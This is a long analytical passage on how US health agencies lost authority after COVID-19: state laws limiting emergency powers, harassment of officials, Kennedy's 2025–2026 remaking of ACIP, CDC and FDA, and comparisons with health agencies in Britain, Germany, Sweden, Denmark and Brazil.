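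On April 18, 2022, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal district judge in Florida, struck down the CDC's mask mandate for public transportation nationwide in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Biden*. The government had argued that masks counted as "sanitation", a measure listed in the Public Health Service Act. Mizelle read that word to cover only measures that clean something, and concluded that masks do not. She also found that the CDC had wrongly skipped public consultation and had explained its decision poorly.

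Mizelle's ruling against the mask mandate seems weaker than the Supreme Court's ruling on evictions. The Supreme Court had objected that evictions were only remotely connected to disease crossing state lines, but requiring masks on interstate flights directly targets the virus as it travels. The mandate lapsed while the government was appealing, and in June 2023 an appeals court declared the case moot and vacated Mizelle's judgment. CDC therefore won't know whether it can require masks on planes until it tries to do so in another pandemic.

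### Restoring control or disarming health officers

Supporters of the state laws say the laws restored a balance that the pandemic had upset. Rob McColley, a Republican state senator in Ohio, argued that the state had in effect given the governor and health department "lawmaking authority" that the constitution doesn't allow, and called for checks and balances. Jonathon Hauenschild of ALEC told KHN that governors are elected but had handed much of their authority to health officials, whom they had often appointed.

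Opponents say the laws took away powers that health officers need. Lawrence Gostin, who helped to update state health laws after the terrorist attacks of 2001, told Stateline that officials must be able to act quickly and flexibly as an epidemic changes, but the new laws are "cast in stone". Karen Sullivan, the health officer in Butte, Montana, told KHN that she feared future outbreaks of measles and whooping cough now that she could no longer order quarantines.

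The democratic argument is strongest for long-lasting orders whose harms are mostly not medical. Keeping schools closed for most of a year should require a legislative vote. Many public health lawyers accept part of this argument. Moran-McCabe and Baumle call the new laws dangerous, but they also recommend principles by the legal scholar Lindsay Wiley under which emergency orders would expire unless officials renewed them. Denmark's 2021 epidemic law, which gave its parliament more control over emergency measures, also suggests that oversight can be compatible with protecting public health. A law that lets a governor act on the first day and requires a vote a month or two later would barely slow the response.

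The argument that legislatures should keep control of health decisions works badly for bans, because a legislature that forbids mask orders is deciding in advance for diseases nobody has seen yet. Governor Asa Hutchinson of Arkansas signed a ban on mask mandates in April 2021, regretted it when the Delta variant arrived, and asked legislators in August to exempt schools. They refused, though a judge blocked the law.

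Some of the laws took choices away from local governments rather than bringing decisions closer to voters. Florida's governor can now cancel local measures that he thinks restrict liberty unnecessarily, and Montana can withhold a fifth of some grants from places that adopt stricter health rules than the state's.

It is unclear how much harm the laws have done. Moran-McCabe and Baumle looked for studies of their effects in May 2022 and found none. They also warned that most research on the restricted measures themselves, such as mask mandates and business closures, was too weak to show precisely which ones worked. Comparing death rates between states wouldn't show how much harm the laws did, because states that passed them already tended to have fewer vaccinated people and looser rules. Many of the laws also took effect when governors were already lifting their restrictions. Another emergency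 would be a better test of the laws, but until then the best evidence is their text, and on that evidence the quarantine limits and outright bans are much more worrying than the time limits.

The effects of laws that limit health powers may take decades to appear. In 1989, during the AIDS epidemic, Oregon passed a law that stopped employers from requiring health workers to get an HIV vaccine if one ever became available. In 2021, that law was an obstacle to requiring COVID-19 vaccination. Wayne Fawbush, one of its sponsors, told KHN he wouldn't have pushed it through if he had known this would happen.

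### From emergency orders to routine vaccines

By 2025 some states had moved from limiting emergency powers to limiting vaccine requirements for any disease. In April of that year Idaho's governor, Brad Little, signed the Idaho Medical Freedom Act, which generally bars governments, businesses and schools from requiring a vaccine or other medical treatment for work, entry or service. Little had vetoed an earlier version a few days before because he worried that it would prevent schools from sending home children with contagious illnesses.

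In September 2025 Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced with Governor Ron DeSantis that the state would try to end all its vaccine mandates, including those for schoolchildren. *Jacobson* didn't prevent this, since it allows states to require vaccination but doesn't oblige them to. The main obstacle was state statute, because only the legislature could repeal the school requirements it had written into law, including those for measles and polio. The state health department had added the other four, among them chickenpox and hepatitis B, by regulation and could remove them the same way.

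## Staff losses and the political takeover of 2025–2026

Many health officials left their posts while legislators were limiting the orders they could issue. *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward, Stone et al., 2022) used a survey of local health departments covering March 2020 to January 2021 and a search of news reports about departures. Of the departments that replied, 57 percent reported harassment of leaders or staff, with at least 1,499 incidents in total. The paper also identified 222 public health officials nationwide who had left their posts, 36 percent of them amid reports of harassment.

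That 57 percent is a share of departments. *Insights from the front line*, a study of Iowa's public health workforce, reports it as the share of American public health workers who had experienced harassment, which looks like a misreading. A 2021 survey cited in *US Adults’ Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* found that 23 percent of workers had been harassed, and other surveys found about 40 percent among those in leadership.

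It is harder to say how many people harassment drove out. Nearly two-thirds of the departures that Ward and colleagues found had no reported link to harassment. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, a 2026 analysis of newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023, identified 28 cases of officials resigning rather than face more of it, but newspapers tend to pick dramatic cases. *Understanding the mental health and intention to leave*, a Canadian study, cites an American one in which 44 percent of public health workers were considering leaving because of the pandemic, though many people who consider leaving a job stay in it. *The Exodus of State and Local Public Health Employees* (Leider, Castrucci and colleagues, 2023) measured actual exits and found that nearly half of the workforce left between 2017 and 2021. That period starts three years before the virus arrived,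 so low pay and retirement must explain a good part of the losses.

The worst violence came on August 8, 2025, when a man fired hundreds of shots from across the street at CDC's headquarters in Atlanta, killing a police officer, David Rose, and then himself. State investigators said he blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his poor health. More than 750 current and former HHS employees then signed a letter accusing the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of endangering them by spreading false claims about vaccines. HHS replied that the signers were politicizing a tragedy.

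Local health officers don't work for CDC, so their departures are only loosely connected to what happened at the federal agencies and didn't cause it. A government that wants to remake a technical agency normally has to worry that voters will object and that it won't find qualified replacements. By 2024, few Republicans still approved of CDC, so a Republican president risked little with his own supporters. The arguments over lockdowns and mandates had also made several doctors and professors famous as critics of the agencies, and they were available as replacements.

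### Kennedy's first months

Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for about twenty years. He ran for president in 2024 and endorsed Donald Trump that August. The Senate confirmed him as health secretary on February 13, 2025, by 52 votes to 48. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and a physician, hesitated publicly, then voted yes in return for several promises. One of them, by Cassidy's account, was to maintain ACIP without changes, but senators have no way to enforce such promises after a vote.

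Peter Marks, the head of FDA's vaccine center, resigned at the end of March after officials told him to resign or be fired. In his resignation letter, he accused Kennedy of wanting support for "misinformation and lies". In the same weeks, HHS announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at FDA and 2,400 at CDC. By August 2026, CDC had lost about a third of its staff to layoffs and resignations, according to the University of Washington (2026). If the agency began 2025 at roughly its 2022 size, it lost more than 4,000 people.

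On May 27, 2025, Kennedy announced in a video that CDC would no longer recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. ACIP had not voted on the change, and CDC had no confirmed director who could have refused to make it.

### The vaccine committee

Two weeks later Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He argued that the committee had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines, that its members had too many ties to drug companies, and that only a "clean sweep" would restore public confidence. He also pointed out that the Biden administration had appointed all 17, most of them in 2024, and that without the dismissals the Trump administration couldn't have named a majority until 2028.

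Kennedy's conflict-of-interest charge mostly described a problem that ACIP had already reduced. About 43 percent of its members reported a conflict in 2000, but by 2024 the share was 5 percent, according to a study by Genevieve Kanter and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*. Kennedy's point about 2028 is more revealing, because overlapping terms are supposed to make a new government wait, as they do at the Federal Reserve. ACIP's members normally served up to four years, but no law stopped the secretary from dismissing them early, so their terms could not force a new secretary to wait.

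Kennedy named eight replacements within days. The chair was Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician who had co-written the Great Barrington Declaration, which argued that governments should protect the vulnerable and let everyone else live normally. Over the next six months the new committee weakened the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccination for newborns.

One formal protection eventually worked, but only after the new members of Kennedy's vaccine panel had been voting for nine months. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, concluded that Kennedy had violated the balance requirement of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the judge found Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people for a panel meant to consist of vaccine experts.

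The US Preventive Services Task Force decides which screenings and other preventive services most insurers must cover for free. Its statute calls for members to be independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure, but the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that the health secretary can remove them at will. In September 2026 Kennedy added eight members, according to HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026).

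### The director's signature

The CDC director's signature on an ACIP recommendation determines which vaccines insurers must cover in full and which the federal Vaccines for Children program supplies (Medical Economics, *Senate confirms Erica Schwartz, M.D., J.D., M.P.H., as CDC director*, 2026). An independent director could therefore have blocked the recommendations of Kennedy's committee by refusing to sign them.

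Congress had recently made the post of CDC director more independent, at least formally, by requiring Senate confirmation. Susan Monarez, a government scientist, was the first director confirmed under this requirement. The Senate approved her in July 2025 by 51 to 47, along party lines, according to BioSpace's *Susan Monarez Confirmed by Senate as CDC Director*.

The White House fired Monarez on August 27, less than a month after she took office. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that she told senators Kennedy had asked her to commit to firing CDC experts and to approve new vaccine guidelines in advance, without review, and that she had refused. Kennedy denied this, saying he had asked her whether she was trustworthy and she had answered no. Her account seems much more likely, because it fits what Kennedy had already done to ACIP and what happened to the vaccine schedule after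 she left.

Three senior officials resigned within hours: Debra Houry, the chief medical officer; Daniel Jernigan, who ran the center for emerging infections; and Demetre Daskalakis, who held the job Nancy Messonnier had when she warned the country in February 2020. Daskalakis wrote that the agency's leaders were using it to produce policies that did not reflect scientific reality. The resignations made the dispute impossible to hide, and several senators demanded explanations. They also meant that three people who could have objected internally to the next decision were gone.

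Jim O'Neill, Kennedy's deputy at HHS, then became acting CDC director. As Kennedy's subordinate, he was unlikely to overrule him. Jay Bhattacharya, the head of the National Institutes of Health and another author of the Great Barrington Declaration, succeeded O'Neill in February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Senate confirms Erica Schwartz as CDC director*. The Senate had confirmed both men, but for other posts. Federal law generally limits an acting official to 210 days after a vacancy opens, and that period ended in March 2026. AJMC's *Senate Confirms Erica Schwartz as CDC Director After Yearlong Vacancy* (2026) mentions questions under that law, but Bhattacharya kept running the agency until August.

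The new requirement for Senate consent failed in an unexpected way, because it gave senators a say in who became director but not in how long the director stayed. For a year, a vacancy suited Kennedy better than a confirmed director would have. CDC changed its wording on vaccines and autism during that vacancy, and Kennedy told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change. An agency that has to publish the secretary's opinion on a scientific question cannot be expected to publish findings that embarrass him.

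### From 17 diseases to 11

On January 5, 2026, CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating every child. ACIP, whose members Kennedy had appointed, had not voted on the change. CDC moved vaccines against flu, rotavirus, hepatitis A, hepatitis B and meningococcal disease into categories for high-risk children or for families to decide on with a doctor.

*DELIVERING GOLD STANDARD CHILDHOOD VACCINE RECOMMENDATIONS FOR AMERICANS* (White House, 2026), an executive order from that August, gives the administration's reasons. HHS had compared the American schedule with those of other rich countries and found that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any of them. According to the order, most of those countries also achieve high vaccination rates through trust and education, without mandates. The shorter list was meant to contain the vaccines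 that every peer country recommends, and families who wanted the others could still get them.

This argument has some merit, since well-run countries do differ over chickenpox and flu vaccines, and a parent who asks why Danish children get fewer shots deserves a good answer. But the method nearly guaranteed a short list, because a list of vaccines that every peer country recommends can't be longer than the shortest schedule among them. A White House memorandum from December 2025 listed 10 diseases in Denmark's schedule, 14 in Japan's and 15 in Germany's. The new American list is Denmark's 10 plus chickenpox. If HHS had kept the vaccines most of these countries recommend, hepatitis B would have stayed on the list, since Germany and Japan vaccinate all infants against it.

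Pediatricians also objected that Denmark can leave a vaccine out more safely, because nearly all Danes have a regular doctor and the health service can identify and follow up the babies of infected mothers. The change did little to improve trust, according to KFF's January poll.

### Turnover at FDA

FDA's new leaders had also criticized the pandemic response. Marty Makary, a surgeon, became commissioner in March 2025 and put Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, in charge of vaccines that May. They soon announced that FDA would approve COVID-19 boosters on the usual evidence only for people over 65 or at high risk, and would want new randomized trials for healthy younger people. In a post reproduced by Clinical Trials Arena, Makary listed this "risk-stratified" policy among Prasad's four main achievements.

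Several European countries already offered boosters mainly to the old and the sick, so the policy was defensible. But in 2025 two of FDA's own leaders, Makary and Prasad, bypassed the agency's outside vaccine advisory committee by publishing the policy in a medical journal two days before the committee was due to meet. In 2020, FDA had used a meeting of the same committee to get its vaccine standards past the White House.

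FDA's legal duties to companies limited what its leaders could do. In early 2026 Prasad refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine made with messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology used in the main COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna publicized the refusal, and Raw Story reported that FDA later agreed to consider the application after some adjustments. A company with a large investment and a right to a decision can resist the agency's leaders more effectively than an adviser whom the secretary can dismiss.

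Makary resigned in May 2026 after 13 months, and accounts of the reason differ. Tablets & Capsules' *Makary Resigns as FDA Head* cites one source who told the Associated Press that he left under pressure from Kennedy, with White House support, and another who told NPR that the dispute was about White House pressure to allow fruit-flavored vapes. Kennedy's supporters were also angry with him because the FDA had approved updated mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. Days after he resigned, the government fired the acting head of the drug center, Tracy Beth Høeg, and replaced the acting head of the vaccine center, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Shuffles Leadership Following Makary’s Exit*. BioSpace's *FDA taps Szarama as acting CBER director as Prasad’s tumultuous tenure ends* notes that the drug center had already had five directors in 2025.

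Much of the FDA's trouble in 2026 looks like plain instability. Kennedy did not get an agency that reliably did what he wanted, if that was his aim. Officials he and Trump chose still approved products that Kennedy's supporters hated. The vape story, if true, concerns a commercial favor unrelated to the pandemic.

The Senate also had some effect on who replaced Makary. Trump nominated Heidi Overton, who led the White House Domestic Policy Council, as permanent commissioner, but withdrew her name in mid-November because Republican senators were wavering. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reported that on November 30 he instead chose another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, an official with ties to Kennedy.

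### The lawsuit and the president's own list

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over the COVID-19 recommendations in July 2025, and later extended their case to ACIP and the childhood schedule. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) describes their central claim that HHS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies must make and justify decisions. Such a claim is useful to a plaintiff because the judge doesn't have to decide whether a vaccine schedule is medically right.

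Murphy's order of March 16, 2026 blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving on ACIP, suspended the January schedule and set aside the new committee's votes. Jonathan Turley, a law professor who often defends the administration, attacked the decision in *Murphy's Law* (2026). He pointed out that the Supreme Court had twice rebuked Murphy in immigration cases, though that has no bearing on whether ACIP was balanced.

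The government appealed only the part about the 13 appointees. In its *MOTION TO EXPEDITE APPEAL AND FOR EXPEDITED BRIEFING SCHEDULE* (2026), the Justice Department complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". That was an exaggeration, since the older recommendations remained in force, but the order did seriously disrupt ACIP, which lost its quorum and canceled two meetings, so it could not make its yearly recommendations on flu shots. At a hearing on October 6, the chief judge of the appeals court, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The judges might well restore the appointees without disputing that Kennedy chose them badly.

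The lawsuit achieved about as much as a procedural lawsuit can. Murphy stopped an unbalanced committee from changing national policy, but he did not reinstate the 17 experts Kennedy had dismissed and could not make Kennedy appoint good replacements.

Trump meanwhile took over the list himself. In May he told federal agencies to align their policies with HHS's comparison of schedules, and on August 10 he issued an order declaring the 11-disease list the country's "Gold Standard" recommendations. *Trump Adds Flexibility to Childhood Vaccine Schedule in Attempt to Combat Autism* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Overton's statement that Trump was giving Americans information the court had blocked. The order also recommends splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three shots once separate shots exist in the United States, and giving children their vaccines at separate visits as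 far as possible.

Trust for America's Health's *Statement in Response to Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) correctly objects that the order bypasses the expert review behind the schedule. The order's claim to a scientific gold standard is misleading, but anyone can see that the president issued the list. In that respect, the order is more honest than what the White House did in August 2020, when it got its preference on testing published as CDC's advice.

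The list has limited legal force. States decide which vaccines schoolchildren need, so its practical effect depends largely on them, as Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) noted. The order's instructions to federal officials could matter more. It directs the attorney general to support lawsuits against state vaccine laws that conflict with religious freedom or parental authority, and federal departments to check whether states receiving grants offer the exemptions the law requires.

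Five days before the order, the Senate had confirmed Erica Schwartz, a former deputy surgeon general, as CDC's director. She told senators that she believed in vaccines and considered mRNA technology safe and effective. KFF Health News' *Trump’s CDC Nominee Praises Vaccines, Without Vowing Independence From Kennedy* notes that her views contradict Kennedy's but that she did not promise to resist him. Cassidy had said he would vote only for a nominee who clearly supported vaccines, according to NOTUS's *Senators Look to Trump’s CDC Director Nominee for Assurances on Vaccines*. Schwartz holds reasonable views, but the president can fire her as quickly as he fired Monarez. At a Washington conference in November, she and Kennedy both named rebuilding trust as a priority for 2027, according to Gliadkovskaya's *Restoring trust* (2026).

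### What states and doctors built instead

Doctors and state governments began replacing CDC's advice well before the courts stepped in. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccines for all children aged 6 to 23 months, after CDC had stopped doing so, and in January 2026 it published a complete schedule that kept the vaccines CDC had just downgraded. The University of Minnesota set up the Vaccine Integrity Project to review evidence as ACIP once had. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint recommendations, and several northeastern states formed a similar group. The main association of health insurers promised to keep covering every vaccine that was on the federal list in September 2025, initially until the end of 2026.

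These substitutes worked better than one might have expected. A pediatrician in Oregon could keep giving the same vaccines, and most families' insurance still paid. But much of the old system depended on ACIP's votes. Many states had written the committee into their laws, such as those on which vaccines pharmacists may give, and had to amend them quickly. The Vaccines for Children program, which supplies vaccines for about half of American children, also follows ACIP, and no medical society can replace that money. A group of states sued over the cuts, and in September 2026 a judge in California let their case proceed because the cuts could plausibly raise the cost of their health programs and force them to rewrite laws, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

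Another weakness of the state alliances is that Democrats govern nearly all of their members. The vaccines recommended for a child now depend partly on which party runs the state. Republican-led Florida, meanwhile, has been trying to abolish its school vaccine requirements.

### How much the pandemic explains

The staff losses and political takeover can be seen as the last stage of the COVID-19 backlash, and the best evidence for this is the people involved. Bhattacharya, Makary, Prasad, Høeg and Kulldorff all became well known by opposing pandemic policies. Kennedy's organization, Children's Health Defense, more than doubled its revenue in 2020, to $6.8 million, the Associated Press found in a 2021 investigation.

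But the agenda predated the pandemic. Kennedy was writing about vaccines and autism in 2005, and Trump had repeatedly suggested a link between them before he first ran for office. Most of their changes in 2025 and 2026 concerned routine childhood vaccines, which had nothing to do with the CDC's mistakes about masks or test kits.

The two men had also come close to an alliance before. In January 2017 Kennedy said after meeting Trump that the president-elect had asked him to lead a commission on vaccine safety, but the commission never formed. Eight years later, with much the same opinions, they took over national vaccine policy. In between, CDC had lost most of its Republican support, which is a good reason to think the pandemic mattered.

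Other things had changed too. In 2024 Kennedy had voters to offer Trump, presumably in return for a cabinet post, among other things. Trump also returned to office much readier to remove officials who displeased him. In August 2025, the month he fired Monarez, he responded to a weak jobs report by firing the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an agency that had played no part in any argument over lockdowns. Trump might therefore have gone after CDC even if the pandemic had never happened. But Republican senators would have found it much harder to put Kennedy in charge of CDC if it had still been as popular among Republicans as it was in 2019.

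## What happened to health agencies in other countries

Health agencies in other countries also made mistakes during the pandemic, and politicians pressured them. But in the six democracies described here, no later government handed the agency to people who rejected much of its work, as Trump did with CDC. Some of these agencies had better legal protection than CDC, some performed better in early 2020, and some were luckier in their politicians.

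### The abolition of Public Health England

Public Health England (PHE) investigated outbreaks, ran laboratories and advised ministers. The government set it up in 2013 as an executive agency, which made it legally part of the health department, much as UK AISI is part of the science department. PHE quickly developed a working coronavirus test but could not produce enough tests. In late January 2020 it could run only 400 to 500 a day. On March 12 Britain stopped testing outside hospitals, and it did not resume widespread community testing until May 18.

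On August 16, 2020, staff at Public Health England (PHE) learned from a newspaper that the government would abolish the agency. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, confirmed it two days later. PHE's chief executive, Duncan Selbie, stood aside the same day, calling it a "sensible moment" to make room for new leadership (Selbie 2020, *A message from Duncan Selbie*). Hancock merged most of PHE with Test and Trace, a service he had created that May, to form what became the UK Health Security Agency. Another new office took over PHE's work on issues such as obesity.

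*Public health by organizational fix?* (Weale, Hunter and colleagues, 2023) uses official inquiries and 13 interviews to compare two explanations for the abolition of Public Health England (PHE). Ministers said PHE was excellent at science but couldn't expand testing. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, testified that the government's chief scientist and chief medical officer had both told him in April 2020 not to trust PHE to build what the country needed. PHE had also turned away university laboratories that offered to help. Critics said ministers were blaming PHE for their own slow response, and every interviewee from the public health community agreed.

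The critics' best argument is about funding. PHE had a budget of £287 million in 2019–20, while the government allocated £37 billion to Test and Trace over two years. Weale and colleagues doubt that the Treasury would have paid for capacity on that scale before a pandemic. Test and Trace also returned results too slowly and was unprepared for the autumn surge, so PHE failed partly because the job was hard.

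Weale and colleagues find neither explanation adequate. They object to the scapegoating theory partly because ministers answer for an agency inside their own department, which made PHE a poor scapegoat. In 2022 the High Court ruled against both PHE and the health secretary over guidance on moving hospital patients into care homes. But ministers could still have tried to shift the blame, even if they were unlikely to succeed. They had evidently decided to abolish PHE before they knew what they wanted instead, because after the announcement the government paid the consulting firm McKinsey more than half a million pounds to work out the new agency's "vision, purpose and narrative".

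PHE's abolition differed from the takeover in the United States, since its successor does much the same science and no party had campaigned against PHE's findings. But it shows that an agency can be abolished without first losing the trust of half the electorate. *Lessons from the demise of Public Health England*, a 2022 report by NIHR ARC South London, a health research group, warned that PHE's successors might also be abolished.

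### "Following the science"

British ministers rarely contradicted their scientists in public. Instead, they said they were "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between March 17 and April 17, 2020. The count comes from *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second major report of the official Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett.

Most of the advice came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of outside and government experts that the chief scientist, Patrick Vallance, convened in January 2020. SAGE advised only on science. Ministers also had to weigh jobs, schooling and what people would tolerate, and the slogan hid that part of their decisions. Vallance told the Inquiry that the slogan "elided the advice with the policy". One expert witness called it a "shield" for ministers. Hallett thinks it may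 have contributed to public abuse of scientists.

The slogan was harder to defend because the public couldn't see the scientific advice. The government kept SAGE's minutes secret until May 29, 2020, more than two months into the first lockdown, following an old practice of releasing them only after a crisis ended. A former chief scientist responded by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which held its discussions in public. The minutes that the government did publish gave a consensus view and left out dissenting opinions. Vallance now says the government should have published the minutes from the start.

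Hallett considers SAGE's advice high in quality but not always right. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, she found that scientists, including Vallance, had been wrong to advise against early lockdowns. The BBC reported that Vallance admitted they had been wrong to think they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave. By mid-March, though, the advice to act was clear. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* cites modeling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

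Hallett recommends that governments publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible in an emergency, along with the minutes of expert groups. The UK government said in March 2026 that it "broadly agrees" with the Inquiry's recommendations. Publishing the economic advice matters as much as the science, because people who see only the scientific papers will assume scientists made the decision.

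In Britain, public trust suffered mainly where ministers had behaved badly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that allegations of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers undermined confidence in the government. Vaccination didn't become a partisan issue. Labour and the Conservatives both promoted it, and by early 2022 about nine in ten people aged 12 and over had received a first dose.

### The Robert Koch Institute's minutes

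The Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's counterpart to the CDC, collects data and advises, while the 16 states order most restrictions. The German government describes RKI as both scientifically independent and subordinate to the health ministry, which supervises the content and legality of its work. A long dispute over the minutes of RKI's crisis team showed why those two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

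The online magazine *Multipolar* sued for the minutes and published the first batch in March 2024, with more than a thousand passages blacked out. One entry from March 16, 2020 said that RKI would raise its risk assessment once a person, whose name was blacked out, gave the signal. Because the name was hidden, some readers suspected that a politician had ordered the change. The federal government said in *Veröffentlichung der Protokolle des Robert-Koch-Instituts zum Corona-Krisenstab* (2024), a reply to the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), that RKI's president had prepared the new assessment with his deputy. It had already said that the hidden name belonged to an RKI employee, so the change was apparently an internal procedure.

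RKI released most of the blacked-out text that May. In July a group of journalists published what they said were all the minutes from 2020 to 2023, according to heise online's *#RKIFiles*. These minutes supported a much stronger complaint. The AfD's questions in the Bundesregierung's *Konsequenzen aus der Veröffentlichung des kompletten Datensatzes aller Sitzungsprotokolle des Robert Koch-Instituts* (2025) quote entries saying that the ministry had refused to let RKI lower its risk rating from "very high" to "high", and that an earlier reduction was politically unwanted because people might take it as a signal to relax. The dispute concerned early 2022, when Karl Lauterbach, a Social Democrat, was health minister.

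Lauterbach said in March 2024 that RKI worked "independently of political instruction", according to the German medical news report *RKI-Protokolle veröffentlicht*. That August he said instead that RKI made recommendations and the ministry bore the political responsibility. His ministry maintained that it had made the decision jointly with RKI. Wolfgang Kubicki, deputy leader of the Free Democrats, then in government with Lauterbach's party, accused him of telling untruths and called for personal consequences (*RKI-Protokolle*).

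The government responded that remarks in the minutes don't necessarily represent RKI's final position. That is a fair point about stray comments, but it doesn't explain a recorded refusal. Lauterbach was entitled to keep restrictions in place even if RKI thought the danger had fallen. But the risk level was supposed to be RKI's own finding, and if the entries are accurate, the ministry changed it for political reasons. This is the same kind of political interference as the White House's rewriting of CDC's testing guidance in August 2020. It may not have been the only case. The minutes for June 29, 2020, when the minister was a Christian Democrat, mention an instruction from the ministry not to change the risk level until July 1. When the AfD asked how often this had happened, the government replied that nobody had kept count of the consultations.

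The German government was more honest about who set the infection threshold. In May 2020, RKI's experts largely opposed using a single infection rate to trigger local restrictions, because districts differ so much in size and in how outbreaks spread, but politicians wanted one anyway. The government later told parliament that the health ministry and the Chancellery had set the threshold.

Germany's Robert Koch Institute (RKI) has kept its status, its leaders have not been purged, and the argument has moved to a parliamentary commission. Its former president, Lothar Wieler, was among the experts at a hearing in March 2026 (Bundestag's *Protokoll der 18. Sitzung* (2026)). The Science Barometer, a regular German survey, found that trust in science and research rose from 46 percent in 2019 to 73 percent in April 2020, then fell to the mid-50s by 2024. The survey question isn't about RKI itself,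 but the results suggest that trust lost much of its early gain rather than collapsing.

### Sweden's independent experts

Sweden's constitution forbids ministers to tell an agency how to decide a particular case or apply a law. The cabinet as a whole can steer agencies through budgets, general instructions and the appointment of their heads, but by custom it leaves expert judgments to them. The Public Health Agency therefore largely shaped the national response in 2020, and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, explained it at regular press conferences.

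Sweden's Public Health Agency relied mostly on voluntary advice. Schools for children under 16 stayed open, as did restaurants, though the government banned gatherings of more than 50 people and visits to care homes. In April 2020, 22 Swedish researchers published an article attacking the agency and calling on politicians to take over. By the end of the year, Sweden's COVID-19 death rate was roughly ten times Norway's and four times Denmark's. Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, received death threats, and the leader of the Sweden Democrats, a right-wing opposition party, called for him to resign. In Ipsos polling for the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, confidence in the agency fell from 68 percent in October 2020 to 52 percent in December, during the second wave.

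The Swedish government's Corona Commission concluded in February 2022 that the country had been right to rely mainly on voluntary measures and avoid a general lockdown, but should have acted earlier and more forcefully in the spring of 2020. It also criticized the government for depending too heavily on one agency's assessments. The agency's record looked better in later figures. By several estimates, Sweden's excess mortality over 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe, though its neighbors had done better in the first year, before vaccines were available.

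Independence protected the agency's decisions but didn't make them right or popular. Elected politicians could still act through legislation, and in January 2021 parliament gave the government new powers to close businesses. In 2020, ministers chose to defer to the agency, which spared them some difficult decisions and left Tegnell to take much of the blame.

### Denmark's epidemic law

The Danish Health Authority has no such protection. It is part of the health ministry's administration, and in March 2020 politicians overrode it. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced one of Europe's first lockdowns and said that the authorities had recommended closing down all unnecessary activity. An expert group appointed by parliament later found that the Health Authority had not recommended anything so sweeping. Frederiksen had presented a political decision as the experts' advice, much as British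 ministers did.

Her decision was popular and deaths stayed low, so this did her little harm at first. A more serious scandal came in November 2020, when her government ordered farmers to kill all of Denmark's farmed mink, about 15 million animals, because a mutated virus was spreading among them. The government had no legal authority to order the killing of healthy herds outside the infected zones. The agriculture minister resigned, and surveys by Aarhus University's HOPE project recorded a fall in trust in the government. Trust in the health authorities held up much better.

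In the spring of 2020, Denmark's parliament rushed through a law that gave the health minister sweeping powers but expired after a year. The government's first draft of a replacement allowed compulsory vaccination in some circumstances, and protesters banged pots outside parliament for weeks. A broad group of parties agreed on the version that took effect in March 2021. The minister must submit major restrictions to a parliamentary committee and can't issue them if a majority objects. If there isn't time, the minister can act first but must withdraw the restriction if the committee then opposes it. An expert commission gives its advice publicly beforehand.

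Unlike Ohio's Senate Bill 22, the Danish law sets no fixed waiting period before officials can reimpose a measure that legislators have rejected. Denmark used the law to lift its last restrictions in September 2021, reimpose some in November when infections rose, and lift them again in February 2022.

The Health Authority was also unusually willing to give people unwelcome news. In April 2021 it stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine because of rare blood clots, although this delayed the program by weeks. Denmark went on to have one of the highest vaccination rates in Europe. This fits the experiments by Petersen and colleagues, in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust, but trust in Denmark was already high.

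### Anvisa against the president

Brazil is the hardest test, because President Jair Bolsonaro was at least as hostile to his health officials as Trump was to his. Bolsonaro dismissed the virus as a "little flu", promoted chloroquine and had four health ministers in about a year. The health ministry gave in to the pressure and in May 2020 recommended chloroquine even for mild cases. In June it stopped publishing total deaths until a Supreme Court justice ordered it to resume.

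Anvisa, the Brazilian agency that approves drugs and vaccines, was much harder to pressure politically. The president nominates its five directors and the Senate confirms them, but the president can't dismiss them at will during their fixed terms. A 2019 law set the terms at five years and barred reappointment, so directors have no reason to please politicians in the hope of a second term.

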